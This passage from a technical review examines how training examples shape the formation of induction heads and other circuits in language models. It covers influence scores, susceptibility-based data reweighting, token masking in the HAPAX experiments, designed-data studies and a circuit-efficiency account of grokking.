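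These predictions rely on an analogy between training a network and adding data in the theory. The theory describes how probabilities shift as the amount of data grows, whereas a network in training has one set of weights at a time and moves by gradient steps. Lee and colleagues call this link the main theoretical gap in their work. Even within the theory, changes in the within-phase part could cancel the peak.

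### A dog, a sparrow and a cat

The clearest tests come from a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then similar animals, such as dogs and cats, from each other.

While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, giving the dog more weight reduced the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, giving the dog more weight increased the loss on the sparrow. The peaks in influence occurred when the network's internal representations of the groups separated.

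Lee and colleagues then retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses on the other items throughout training. The differences rose and fell in a pattern similar to the Bayesian scores, as did those from an exact mathematical analysis of the network. The results somewhat overstate the match with the Bayesian scores, because they displayed the sampling settings that correlated best with the retraining results. But the retraining itself shows that the effect of removing an example can change sign during training. The network eventually fits all eight items, so comparing only the final losses would presumably have missed most of these changes.

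In another experiment, they removed the dog for 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, and repeated this with starting times 200 passes apart. Removing the dog around pass 3,000 hurt the network's learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier than for the cat, as expected if the network learns what animals have in common before it learns what mammals have in common.

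This is direct evidence that the timing of exposure matters, but the change in loss was measured only during the 100 passes when the dog was missing, so it doesn't show whether the network later made up for the gap. A lasting effect would matter more for circuit formation.

### Timing and the induction circuit

Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the text and calculated the influence between groups at the public checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Very early in training, opening brackets and similar marks helped the model learn about closing ones, and vice versa, but this influence soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart.

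They classified a token as part of an induction pattern if it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the text. The influence between such tokens strengthened from around step 128 for about 30,000 steps, then weakened. Step 128 is well before the steep rise in induction scores that Chen and colleagues found between steps 1,200 and 2,000. One possible reason is that repeated pairs include common phrases such as "of the", which a model can learn to predict from general word statistics without an induction circuit.

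In a more specific test, Lee and colleagues used sequences whose second half repeated a random first half. They trained a 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly and peaked before settling, while the influence between the random halves hardly changed. The induction heads' scores began to rise just before the influence did, so in this run the influence changed only after the circuit had begun to form.

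They also changed when a model received extra training on induction patterns. They trained a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In each altered run, the loss on induction-pattern tokens counted four times as much for 500 steps, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order.

In the unaltered run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest periods delayed their formation or prevented stable heads from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 barely changed when the heads formed, although the induction score stayed high for longer after its peak. When the extra weight began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the score rose rapidly while the weight was in place, and heads formed as early as step 5,000. The comparison uses the highest score among all the heads in the relevant layer, so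 induction moving from one head to another within that layer would not explain the results.

This experiment is the best evidence that timing matters for a circuit, but it has weaknesses. Lee and colleagues report only one run for each period, and small differences early in training can have large effects later. The experiment also lacks a control run with extra weight on other tokens. Multiplying part of the loss by four early in training might disrupt learning whichever tokens were weighted, in which case the delay would have little to do with induction.

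### Are the influential examples spread evenly?

A finding by Chen and colleagues seems at first to contradict all this. They divided their scored examples into intervals of 100 training steps and found that high-scoring examples and their scores were evenly distributed across the intervals, with no burst of such examples just before the induction head's score rose.

They then replaced the high-scoring examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14-million-parameter model's training with high-scoring examples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets produced induction scores more than three standard errors higher than random replacements did.

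Chen and colleagues changed where in the data the examples came from but kept the time of exposure the same, training the model on all the replacements between steps 1,400 and 1,500. Lee and colleagues changed when the model received extra training on a type of token. The two findings can both be true. A page of XML from the data for step 1,900 could be just as useful as one from step 1,400 if the model sees both at step 1,450, and both could be useless at step 50.

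The even distribution is also unsurprising if the training data are well mixed, because each interval of 102,400 sequences then contains about the same proportion of XML, LaTeX and other repetitive text. Scoring every example at one set of weights therefore gives each interval about the same distribution of scores, whether or not the head could learn from the text at the time. Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as extending across all of training, but they measured it only within the formation windows.

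Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads form once the model has seen enough useful text, and that high-scoring examples shorten the wait. One result conflicts with the simplest version of this idea, in which the timing of the extra text shouldn't matter. Suppose the head needs 7,000 units of useful text and ordinary training supplies one unit per step. Quadrupling the supply for 500 steps adds 1,500 units, so the head should form at step 5,500, whether the extra text comes at the beginning or just before the head forms. But in the 3-million-parameter model, extra weight near the beginning made the head form later.

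The effects of training examples could still accumulate once the previous-token head is in place. In the 14-million-parameter model, that head forms between steps 0 and 1,199, mostly before the induction head does. Text that is useful for induction might have little effect until the previous-token head provides the information the induction head needs. This would also explain why the circuit forms abruptly without any change in the data.

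The retraining experiments on the Pythia models don't rule out the possibility that high-scoring examples for an induction head help only after the model has reached a certain stage. The earliest point at which Chen and colleagues inserted such examples was step 600, in the 160-million-parameter model. Inserting the same examples at step 100 would be a more direct test.

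## Can a circuit be prevented by removing every instance of a pattern?

Removing a tenth of the examples only delayed the induction heads in the Pythia models, perhaps because the rest also contained a lot of repetition. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, the text used to train Pythia, completed a pair that had already appeared in the same sequence.

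At that rate, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contains about 650 that an induction head could help predict. The 1,024,000 sequences scored for the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model contain about 665 million such tokens. Chen and colleagues removed 100,000 sequences. Even if an induction head could have helped predict every token in them, that would be 205 million tokens, less than a third of the total.

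To remove the whole pattern, researchers have to work with individual tokens. The training loss is an average over predictions, so they can give each prediction its own weight. If the prediction of a token has a weight of 0, the model still reads that token as context for later predictions but isn't trained to predict it.

### Scoring a token by susceptibility

One way to choose the tokens is by susceptibility, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted from physics in *Structural Inference*. It describes how much a measure of a component's structure changes when the training distribution shifts slightly, just as magnetic susceptibility describes how much a material's magnetisation changes when the field around it changes slightly.

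For a component C, such as an attention head, the measure is

φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with all weights outside C held at their trained values

where L is the average loss and w* stands for the trained weights. It gives the increase in loss when only the head's weights change. Software averages φ_C over nearby settings of the weights, sampled as for the Bayesian influence function. The average reflects how much the head's weights can vary without greatly increasing the loss.

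Suppose the training distribution now shifts slightly towards a token y in a context x. Apart from a constant factor, the average of φ_C changes at the rate

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. The formula subtracts L because giving one token a larger share of the distribution leaves less for the others. It has the same form as the influence score that Lee and colleagues used, but the quantity of interest belongs to one component.

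Suppose two settings of a head's weights are equally probable. The first leaves the average loss unchanged and the second raises it by 0.1. For a repeated name, ℓ_xy − L is 1 in the first setting and 3 in the second. The covariance is 0.05, so the susceptibility is −0.05. Damage to the head makes the name especially hard to predict, which suggests the head normally helps predict it. If the 1 and the 3 were swapped, the susceptibility would be +0.05, and the head would probably be lowering the name's probability, perhaps by promoting a different token. Baker and colleagues interpret the signs this way after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

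They also found that susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in a token's loss from removing a head. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. The low correlation also means that removing heads doesn't independently support their interpretation of the susceptibilities' signs, so retraining is an important test.

### From a desired change to a set of weights

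Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to work backwards from a desired change in the network to a change in the data. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with a row for each component and a column for each token. If dh lists small changes in the tokens' weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the components' average values of φ_C, then, ignoring the constant factor,

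dμ = χ dh

A singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into a sum of simpler pieces:

χ = Σ_a σ_a u_a v_aᵀ

Each piece pairs a pattern in the data, v_a, with a structure in the weights, u_a. The pattern lists how much to change each token's weight, the structure lists how each component responds, and σ_a is the strength of the response.

Take a model with two heads and two tokens, where each token has a susceptibility of 3 for one head and 1 for the other:

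χ = [3 1; 1 3]

Raising both tokens' weights by the same amount changes both heads' values by 4 times that amount. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the heads' values in opposite directions, each by 2 times that amount. These are the two pairs, with strengths 4 and 2.

Wang and Murfet's patterning equation reverses the calculation:

dh = χ† dμ_target

The symbol χ† stands for the pseudoinverse, which divides by each pair's strength instead of multiplying by it. In the example, the equation gives weight changes of (0.25, 0.25) for raising both heads' values by 1. It gives larger changes, (0.5, −0.5), for raising the first value by 1 and lowering the second by 1, because the second pair is weaker.

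Many different reweightings would produce the same change, because a real dataset has far more tokens than the model has heads. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest one, measured by the sum of the squared weight changes. If none of the pairs includes the desired structure, no reweighting of these tokens can produce it, at least for small changes.

### Removing induction tokens from a small model

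Wang and Murfet tested this on a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. In the trained model, the second pair in the decomposition links induction patterns in the data to the induction circuit. For instance, in a scientific abstract, rare biological terms have strongly negative scores on this pair's data pattern, but only from their second appearance onwards.

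The match is imperfect because the data pattern contrasts induction patterns with word endings, while the structure in the weights contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model. The pair also accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the original model's susceptibilities, compared with 96% for the first pair.

If the target is the structure in the second pair, the solution to the patterning equation is to reweight tokens in proportion to that pair's data pattern. The experiment therefore tests whether the pairing is real but makes little use of the inversion. Wang and Murfet apply the equation to a harder problem in a separate task with brackets.

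A token with a score below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the version of the experiment. A token with a score above 0 always kept a weight of 1. Tokens with scores in between received intermediate weights, so a token with a score of −1 had a weight of 0.5 in the version that used 0 and 2.5 in the version that used 4. This only roughly follows the equation, which would also change the weights of tokens with positive scores.

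Wang and Murfet trained four models with different random seeds for each version. They scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps and repeated that text until about step 20,000, well after the circuit normally forms. Scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the previous-token heads were weaker too. The paper's conclusion says the circuit didn't form at all, which is slightly stronger than its description of the results. With a weight of 4, induction heads formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. These models often had three induction heads, while ordinary models typically had one and sometimes two.

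Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on induction tokens during the first 500 steps delayed the circuit. Wang and Murfet also applied extra weight from the beginning but kept it in place, and the circuit formed sooner. If early emphasis does delay the circuit, later emphasis seems to more than make up for it.

Wang and Murfet don't report what share of the tokens they reweighted. If the scores are centred on zero, as is usual in this kind of analysis, many tokens probably had negative scores and lost at least a little weight in the 0 version.

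In a comparison of one model from each version, the unaltered model had the lowest loss on ordinary text and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. Most of the loss curves separated around the time the circuit would normally form, as expected if much of the difference came from the missing circuit. Extra weight also raised the loss, so having more induction heads didn't make the model better at predicting ordinary text.

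The experiment has no control that removes the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the heads' susceptibilities to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Some of the effect on the circuit may therefore have come from a more general disruption of training.

### The same idea in a larger model

Şahin and colleagues ran the missing control on a much larger model, with 1 billion parameters. Their training method, HAPAX, gives a weight of 0 in the loss to any token that completes a repeated pair. In the sequence A B C D A B, the model isn't trained to predict the second B, but it is still trained to predict the second A. The method doesn't need susceptibilities because software can find the pairs directly.

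The models were trained for 19,900 steps with the Pythia settings and tested on copying with strings of 25 random tokens. At step 5,000, the ordinary model copied correctly 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A model trained without as many tokens as HAPAX removed, but chosen at random, scored 93.5%. The choice of tokens therefore matters far more than the number removed.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The gap was larger at step 5,000, so the HAPAX model's copying probably kept improving slowly even though training never directly rewarded it.

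One possible reason is that the rule for finding pairs misses near-repetitions. The vocabulary contains one token for "National" and another for the same word with a space in front. Copying the first would be a useful step towards predicting the second, but the rule doesn't match the two. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that treats tokens as matching if the model represents them similarly. It removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and copying accuracy was 89% lower than in the ordinary model.

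The HAPAX model also had fewer attention heads with high prefix-matching scores. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80%, but in the HAPAX model only one did, and its score rose gradually. Among the ten heads with the highest scores in each model, six lowered the probability of the correct token in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the ordinary model. A high prefix-matching score is therefore weaker evidence of a working induction circuit in the HAPAX model than in the ordinary one.

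Some prefix matching may remain because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining pieces of a word. To test whether later heads can use information from these heads without being trained to copy, Şahin and colleagues replaced the output of one layer in an untrained model with the output from a partly trained model that had previous-token heads. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Scores rose for two of the three heads that eventually matched prefixes best in the HAPAX model. The increase is small, but it suggests that the random starting weights can make some heads more likely than others to match prefixes.

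Attempts to suppress the circuit without changing what the model learns to predict were less successful. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they repeatedly reset the weights of any head that began to match prefixes, a 160-million-parameter model developed three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem able to learn another way to copy as long as copying reduces the loss.

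### Why removing examples has a weaker effect

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and Murfet | Şahin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Whole sequences with high influence scores | The loss on tokens with strongly negative scores | The loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair |
| Amount | At most about 10% of the scored sequences | Not reported | 31.7% of all tokens |
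| When | During the formation window | Throughout training | Throughout training |
| Model | 14 to 160 million parameters | 3 million parameters, attention only | 1 billion parameters |
| Effect on induction heads | Mostly a delay | Almost none formed | Fewer and weaker heads |

The results probably differ mainly because Chen and colleagues left most of the repeated pairs in place. Even if their more extreme experiment masked a random 95% of the sequences throughout the window, the remaining 51,200 sequences would still have contained about 33 million repeated pairs. The stricter HAPAX rule also fits this explanation, since it removes more of the pattern and suppresses copying further. However, it also removes a lot of other useful training.

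Removing every sequence that contains a repeated pair would discard nearly all the training data. Researchers can instead remove every repeated pair by removing individual tokens. This leaves the rest of each sequence in place, so the model can still learn about grammar, facts and unrepeated words.

The duration of the masking could matter just as much. Chen and colleagues stopped masking at the end of the window, so the heads could recover on unaltered text. In the two token experiments, the masking never stopped. Those two experiments show that the circuit doesn't form properly while the pattern is missing from the loss, but it might form quickly if the pattern returned. A simple test would be to remove the tokens only during the formation window and then restore them.

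The type of model seems less important. An induction circuit might be unusually easy to prevent in a two-layer model because the circuit has few other places to form. But token removal still had a large effect in the HAPAX model, which has many more heads than the two-layer model and is larger than any model in the example-removal experiments.

The tokens that Wang and Murfet removed are nearly a blocking set for the circuit up to step 20,000, and might be one under a high enough threshold. But neither token experiment looked for a small blocking set. Removing half of the repeated pairs, or only the rare ones, might have been enough.

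### Does the model lose in-context learning too?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions later in the same text without any change to its weights. Chen and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia articles as the loss at token 500 minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. A more negative result means the model benefits more from the context. This ability rose and fell with the induction scores in their retraining experiments.

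Chen and colleagues regard the link as causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. They acknowledge that other factors could be involved. Since removing an example affects the whole network, the induction head and the use of context could change together without one causing the other.

Şahin and colleagues instead tested whether models could learn a task from five examples in a prompt. They distinguished extractive tasks, in which the prompt contains the answer, from abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce something new. An example of an abstractive task is answering "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

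The HAPAX model did much worse on most extractive tasks. When the task was to choose the first of three items, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. On the 34 abstractive tasks, however, the two models had similar average accuracy:

| Type of abstractive task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
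| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so in the first test the correct answer often appears among the five examples and a model can get it right by copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second test, shown in the last two columns, that excluded examples containing that answer.

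The HAPAX model's advantage in the second test probably overstates its ability. A model is always wrong when it copies an answer in this test, because the examples never include the correct one. In a task with two possible answers, all five examples would give the wrong answer. The word-form and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because excluding the correct answer hardly changed their results. The HAPAX model did better on both, although neither model could translate many words.

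The HAPAX model could still copy to some extent, so the experiment shows that abstractive learning can survive a large reduction in copying, but not that it can survive without any copying. Under the stricter rule, which suppressed copying further, average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% in the first test and 12.8% in the second. Şahin and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of other useful training, but their experiment can't rule out that the weaker circuit also contributed. The main results come from one seed, though two more seeds and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

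### How both findings can be true

The measure used by Chen and colleagues averages over all tokens, so better copying alone can improve it substantially. Suppose a third of the tokens at position 500 are copyable, and an induction circuit reduces the loss on them from 4 to 1. The other two thirds have a loss of 3 with or without the circuit. The average loss at that position then falls from 3.33 to 2.33. The first 50 tokens offer fewer chances to copy, so their loss changes less. In-context learning therefore appears to improve a lot, even though the model is no better at predicting tokens it can't copy.

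Şahin and colleagues found evidence of this in their own models. They used a very similar measure, the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. On ordinary text, the measure rose suddenly during training in the ordinary model and got worse in the HAPAX model. When they used only positions where copying couldn't give the right answer, the rise disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

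The HAPAX model also had a much higher overall loss at step 5,000, at 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model with random tokens removed. The gap of 1.09 between the HAPAX and ordinary models means the HAPAX model typically gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the ordinary model did. Much of this gap came from repeated text. Some of it may not involve the circuit, because HAPAX also removes common pairs such as "of the".

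The two findings therefore conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues show that the benefit from context, averaged over all tokens, changes with the induction heads, and copying could account for most of this. Şahin and colleagues show that a model can learn certain abstractive tasks from examples while its copying is weak. To connect the results, researchers could repeat the example-removal experiments and measure the benefit from context only on tokens that can't be copied. This would be more practical than testing abstractive tasks in the small Pythia models, because even the 1-billion-parameter models do poorly on many of these tasks.

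Other attention heads may explain how abstractive learning survives. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy whole words or meanings instead of single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that these heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words, while ordinary induction heads are essential for copying nonsense exactly. When they disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word. Şahin and colleagues confirmed that concept heads still formed in the HAPAX model, as did function-vector heads, which help a model carry out the task shown by examples in its prompt.

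But an ordinary model may rely on parts of the induction circuit for tasks that a HAPAX model can learn to do differently. Şahin and colleagues found that disabling just two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on in-context tasks to nearly zero, whereas the HAPAX models were less affected. Disabling a head after training shows how much the finished model depends on it. A model trained without the pattern from the start can develop other methods, so it may still learn a task that an ordinary model needs the circuit to do.

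## What does designed training data reveal about the examples a circuit needs?

Removing every repeated pair from natural text also removes a lot of other useful training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They then know which examples can teach the circuit and how many there are.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, designed a task of this kind for a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contains a picture of a handwritten character, its label, a second picture and its label, and then one of the two pictures again, whose label the model has to supply. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so remembering a character's earlier label doesn't help. The model has to find the earlier copy of the picture and repeat the label that came after it, which is what an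 induction circuit does.

There are 50 pictures, so there are 50 × 49 ways to choose the first two, and either one can come back at the end. Five labels give 20 ordered pairs, and Singh and colleagues kept four of these for testing. This leaves

50 × 49 × 2 × 16 = 78,400

possible training sequences, all of which call for the same computation. Nobody can make a similar count for the 1,024,000 Pythia sequences that Chen and colleagues scored.

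Designed data also lets researchers change one property, such as the number of labels, and keep the rest fixed. The models can be small, so training dozens of them from scratch is practical. But what a circuit needs from natural text might differ from what it needs from an artificial task.

### From behaviour to circuits

Early work with designed data studied how models behave, but not the circuits responsible. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues also used sequences of pictures and labels, to study whether a model answers from the sequence in its input or from associations stored in its weights.

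Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) summarise the results in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Models relied more on context and less on stored associations when similar items appeared in clusters, when the pictures within a class varied, and when the membership of the classes changed. A Zipfian distribution of labels, in which a few are very common and most are rare, instead produced high levels of both abilities.

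These results show that the data can change whether a model uses context, but they don't identify the components responsible. Singh and colleagues measured the components directly, scoring each head by its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one.

At first, the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, with about 50% accuracy. Its loss then fell abruptly as the induction heads formed, and its accuracy rose to 99.99%. It also did well on 100 new characters and on the held-out pairs of labels, so it had not simply memorised the training sequences.

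All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. With only the strongest head left in the second layer, accuracy was still about 98%. Singh and colleagues then trained eight new models, each with a different head as the only one working in that layer. All of them learned the task, but more slowly than the full model. Any of the eight heads can therefore learn induction from the data in this task, and the starting weights influence which head learns it first.

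### Fixing part of a circuit during training

Singh and colleagues studied how the parts of the circuit develop by fixing chosen activations while the rest of the network trained, a method they call clamping. Their software exposes every value the network computes between its input and output. The researchers supply replacement values and a mask that marks where to use them. At each training step, the network runs with these replacements, and gradient descent adjusts the remaining weights.

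In the single-head experiments, the researchers fixed the output of the other seven heads at zero throughout training, so the rest of the network could adapt to their absence.

Clamping can also reveal gradual progress that an overall score hides. Suppose a circuit's score is the product of three parts, and each part grows steadily from 0 to 1. When all three are halfway, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. When they reach 0.9, it is 0.73. The score rises steeply at the end even though no part changes suddenly. If a researcher clamps two of the parts, fixing them at 1, the score equals the third part and shows its steady growth.

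Singh and colleagues used clamping to identify three subcircuits that develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the abrupt transition. One of them copies the label from the input to the output. Most earlier work had treated copying as easy and focused on how the circuit finds the right place to copy from. Singh and colleagues also found that properties of the data affect when the transition happens, and they attribute this to the data's effect on each subcircuit.

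The same approach could help with tracing. A training example might improve the copying subcircuit while the matching subcircuit is still too weak for the improvement to affect the score. If researchers held the matching at its ideal value, they could measure that example's contribution.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues began with natural text. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web pages, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context length C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also used six Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. To find when induction heads began to form, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the point where the first two lines met.

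Across 35 models, the number of training steps before this point was approximately

steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the equation gives about 2,800 steps, and the average over three random seeds was about 3,200. With a batch size of 512, the equation gives about 780 steps, and the average was about 810.

The number of training examples an induction circuit needs varies with batch size, even for one kind of text. With the same text and context length, the heads began to form after about 51,000 sequences at a batch size of 16, but after about 416,000 at a batch size of 512. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but the model still takes only one step per batch.

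Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers include the batch size multiplied by the context length. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the equation still explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

They found no significant effect of model size. All the Pythia models have the same batch size and context length, so the equation predicts that their heads begin to form at about step 390. But in the 14-million-parameter model, which was not part of the fit, Chen and colleagues found that the steep rise began around step 1,200. The windows they chose for the larger models also ended earlier as model size increased. The two groups define the start of the rise differently, but size may matter more for very small models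 than the equation implies.

### Does more repetition make the heads form sooner?

Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, so the effect of context length could come from the extra repetition. To separate the two, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context length at 64 tokens and selected natural passages to vary the share with at least one repeated pair from 30% to 100%.

At 30% repetition, induction heads didn't form within the billion tokens of training. At 40% and above, more repetition made the score rise more steeply but didn't clearly change when the rise began. The result on timing is uncertain because the comparison included only seven runs, which showed a statistically insignificant trend towards an earlier start.

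The failure at 30% helps interpret Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the induction score still rose after they masked a random 95% of the training examples. Random masking greatly reduces the number of repetitive examples but leaves their share of the remaining text about the same, whereas Aoyama and colleagues reduced that share. The two experiments suggest that the proportion of repetitive text may matter more than its total amount, perhaps because text without repetition pulls the weights in other directions.

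Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer also prevented the heads from forming, although the models trained on the same web pages. More than 95% of these short sequences contained no repeated pair. Researchers can therefore block the circuit without removing any text, by cutting it into pieces so short that few contain a repeated pair.

### Frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues next separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that come before the same token as last time. Take the sequence

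A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. Of these four, the second A again comes before B, and the second E again comes before F. The second B comes before E instead of C, and nothing comes after the final F. The reliability is therefore 2/4.

Earlier studies described clustered data as bursty, and measuring frequency and reliability makes that idea more precise. Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens using pair statistics from real web text. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. In the second half, a program chose the tokens to produce a set frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities.

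Induction heads formed only when the two numbers were high enough. A fitted curve puts the boundary at

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the reliability has to be about 0.37 for heads to form, and at a frequency of 0.9, about 0.16. This boundary is approximate, since heads did form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

Aoyama and colleagues conclude that reliability matters more than frequency. They say that a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives the same number of repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in the first case. The comparison is less simple than that, because at a reliability of 0.9, their published procedure usually follows a repeated token by copying the next token too, which then counts as another repeat. By this report's arithmetic, nearly half the tokens in the second half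 of a sequence in the first case would be repeats, not a tenth.

Another pair of results supports their conclusion better. By the same arithmetic, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, about 4% of the tokens in the second half complete a repeated pair, and induction heads formed. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, about 9% do, but induction heads didn't form. In this second kind of text, a head that copied would be wrong nine times out of ten. Whether induction heads form therefore seems to depend on the cases where copying fails as well as those where it works.

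This may help explain why text chosen by influence score strengthened an induction head more than control text with the same repeated pairs and triples. The control text could have contained more repeated tokens that were followed by a different token than before, which would have made copying less reliable.

A third experiment tested whether repetition alone is enough. Aoyama and colleagues generated nine artificial languages that differed in how common each token was, whether a token affected what came next, and whether tokens fell into categories with similar neighbours. They combined each language with three levels of repetition.

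| Frequency and reliability | Languages in which induction heads formed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the language with a Zipfian distribution, dependence between neighbours and categories |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All six with dependence between neighbours |

The other properties therefore mattered mainly when the amount of repetition was near the boundary. The results in the table use the prefix-matching score, but in some languages without dependence between neighbouring tokens, heavy repetition produced heads that promoted the correct token despite having low prefix-matching scores. Whether the data were sufficient for the circuit again depends on how researchers measure the circuit. The languages without dependence were also much less predictable, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of dependence from those of predictability.

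### When the number of examples matters more than which ones

Grokking is a network's delayed success on new problems in tasks such as modular addition. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between memorising circuits, which store the answer to each training problem, and generalising circuits, which use a method that also works on new problems. Either kind can answer all the training problems correctly.

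The competition depends on weight decay, which penalises large weights. If θ stands for the weights, training minimises

average loss + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits for the correct answers reduce the first term, but producing them usually takes larger weights, which increase the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Even after the network answers every training problem correctly, gradient descent can reduce the total further by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

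A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store every new answer. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to a new problem, so its efficiency should stay about the same. Suppose that, to produce logits of a certain size, the generalising circuit needs weights with a total length ‖θ‖ of 30, while the memorising circuit needs √D for D training problems. The memorising circuit is more efficient until D reaches 900, after which the generalising circuit is. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

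They used the theory to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network has already learned the general method, further training on a dataset well below the critical size should make it return to memorising. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and the network may generalise only partly. Their experiments showed both effects. In one case of partial generalisation, accuracy on new problems improved late in training but stopped at 83%.

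The researchers also tested their explanation in a simplified model with two fixed tables of answers, one for each kind of circuit. Training adjusted only how strongly the model used each table. The delay appeared when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. The model never generalised when that table was less efficient, and there was no delay when both tables were equally quick to learn. This shows that the proposed causes are enough to produce the delay, but not that real networks work the same way, because the researchers built those causes into the model.

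If every problem is equally hard to memorise, the theory implies that only the number of problems matters. Suppose a network has 4,000 training problems and needs at least 2,000 of them to favour the generalising circuit. Removing any 2,001 would then block that circuit, and removing fewer would not, however the individual problems were ranked.

The number of training examples can't be the only thing that matters, because a dataset of 2,000 problems might leave out every problem that involves the number 7, and the network might then learn a method that fails for 7. Researchers could test how much the choice of examples matters by training networks on many different subsets of the same size and comparing how often the generalising circuit dominates. The threshold is also gradual, since networks trained on datasets near the critical size use a mixture of both circuits.

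Eichin and colleagues found that the influence of weight decay grew late in the training of their addition network. This is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't test the threshold.

Experiments on circuit formation usually don't test whether a circuit still needs its training examples after it has formed. In modular addition, it apparently does, because removing enough of the original problems makes the network lose the general method and return to memorising, even when no conflicting data is added. In a similar experiment with induction heads, researchers would let the heads form and then stop training the model on repeated pairs.

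The critical size may not carry over to language models. A network learning modular addition trains on the same few thousand problems repeatedly, so memorising them reduces its loss. A language model usually trains on each sequence only once or a few times, and memorising one page does little to reduce its loss on the next.

### From attributed examples to generated ones

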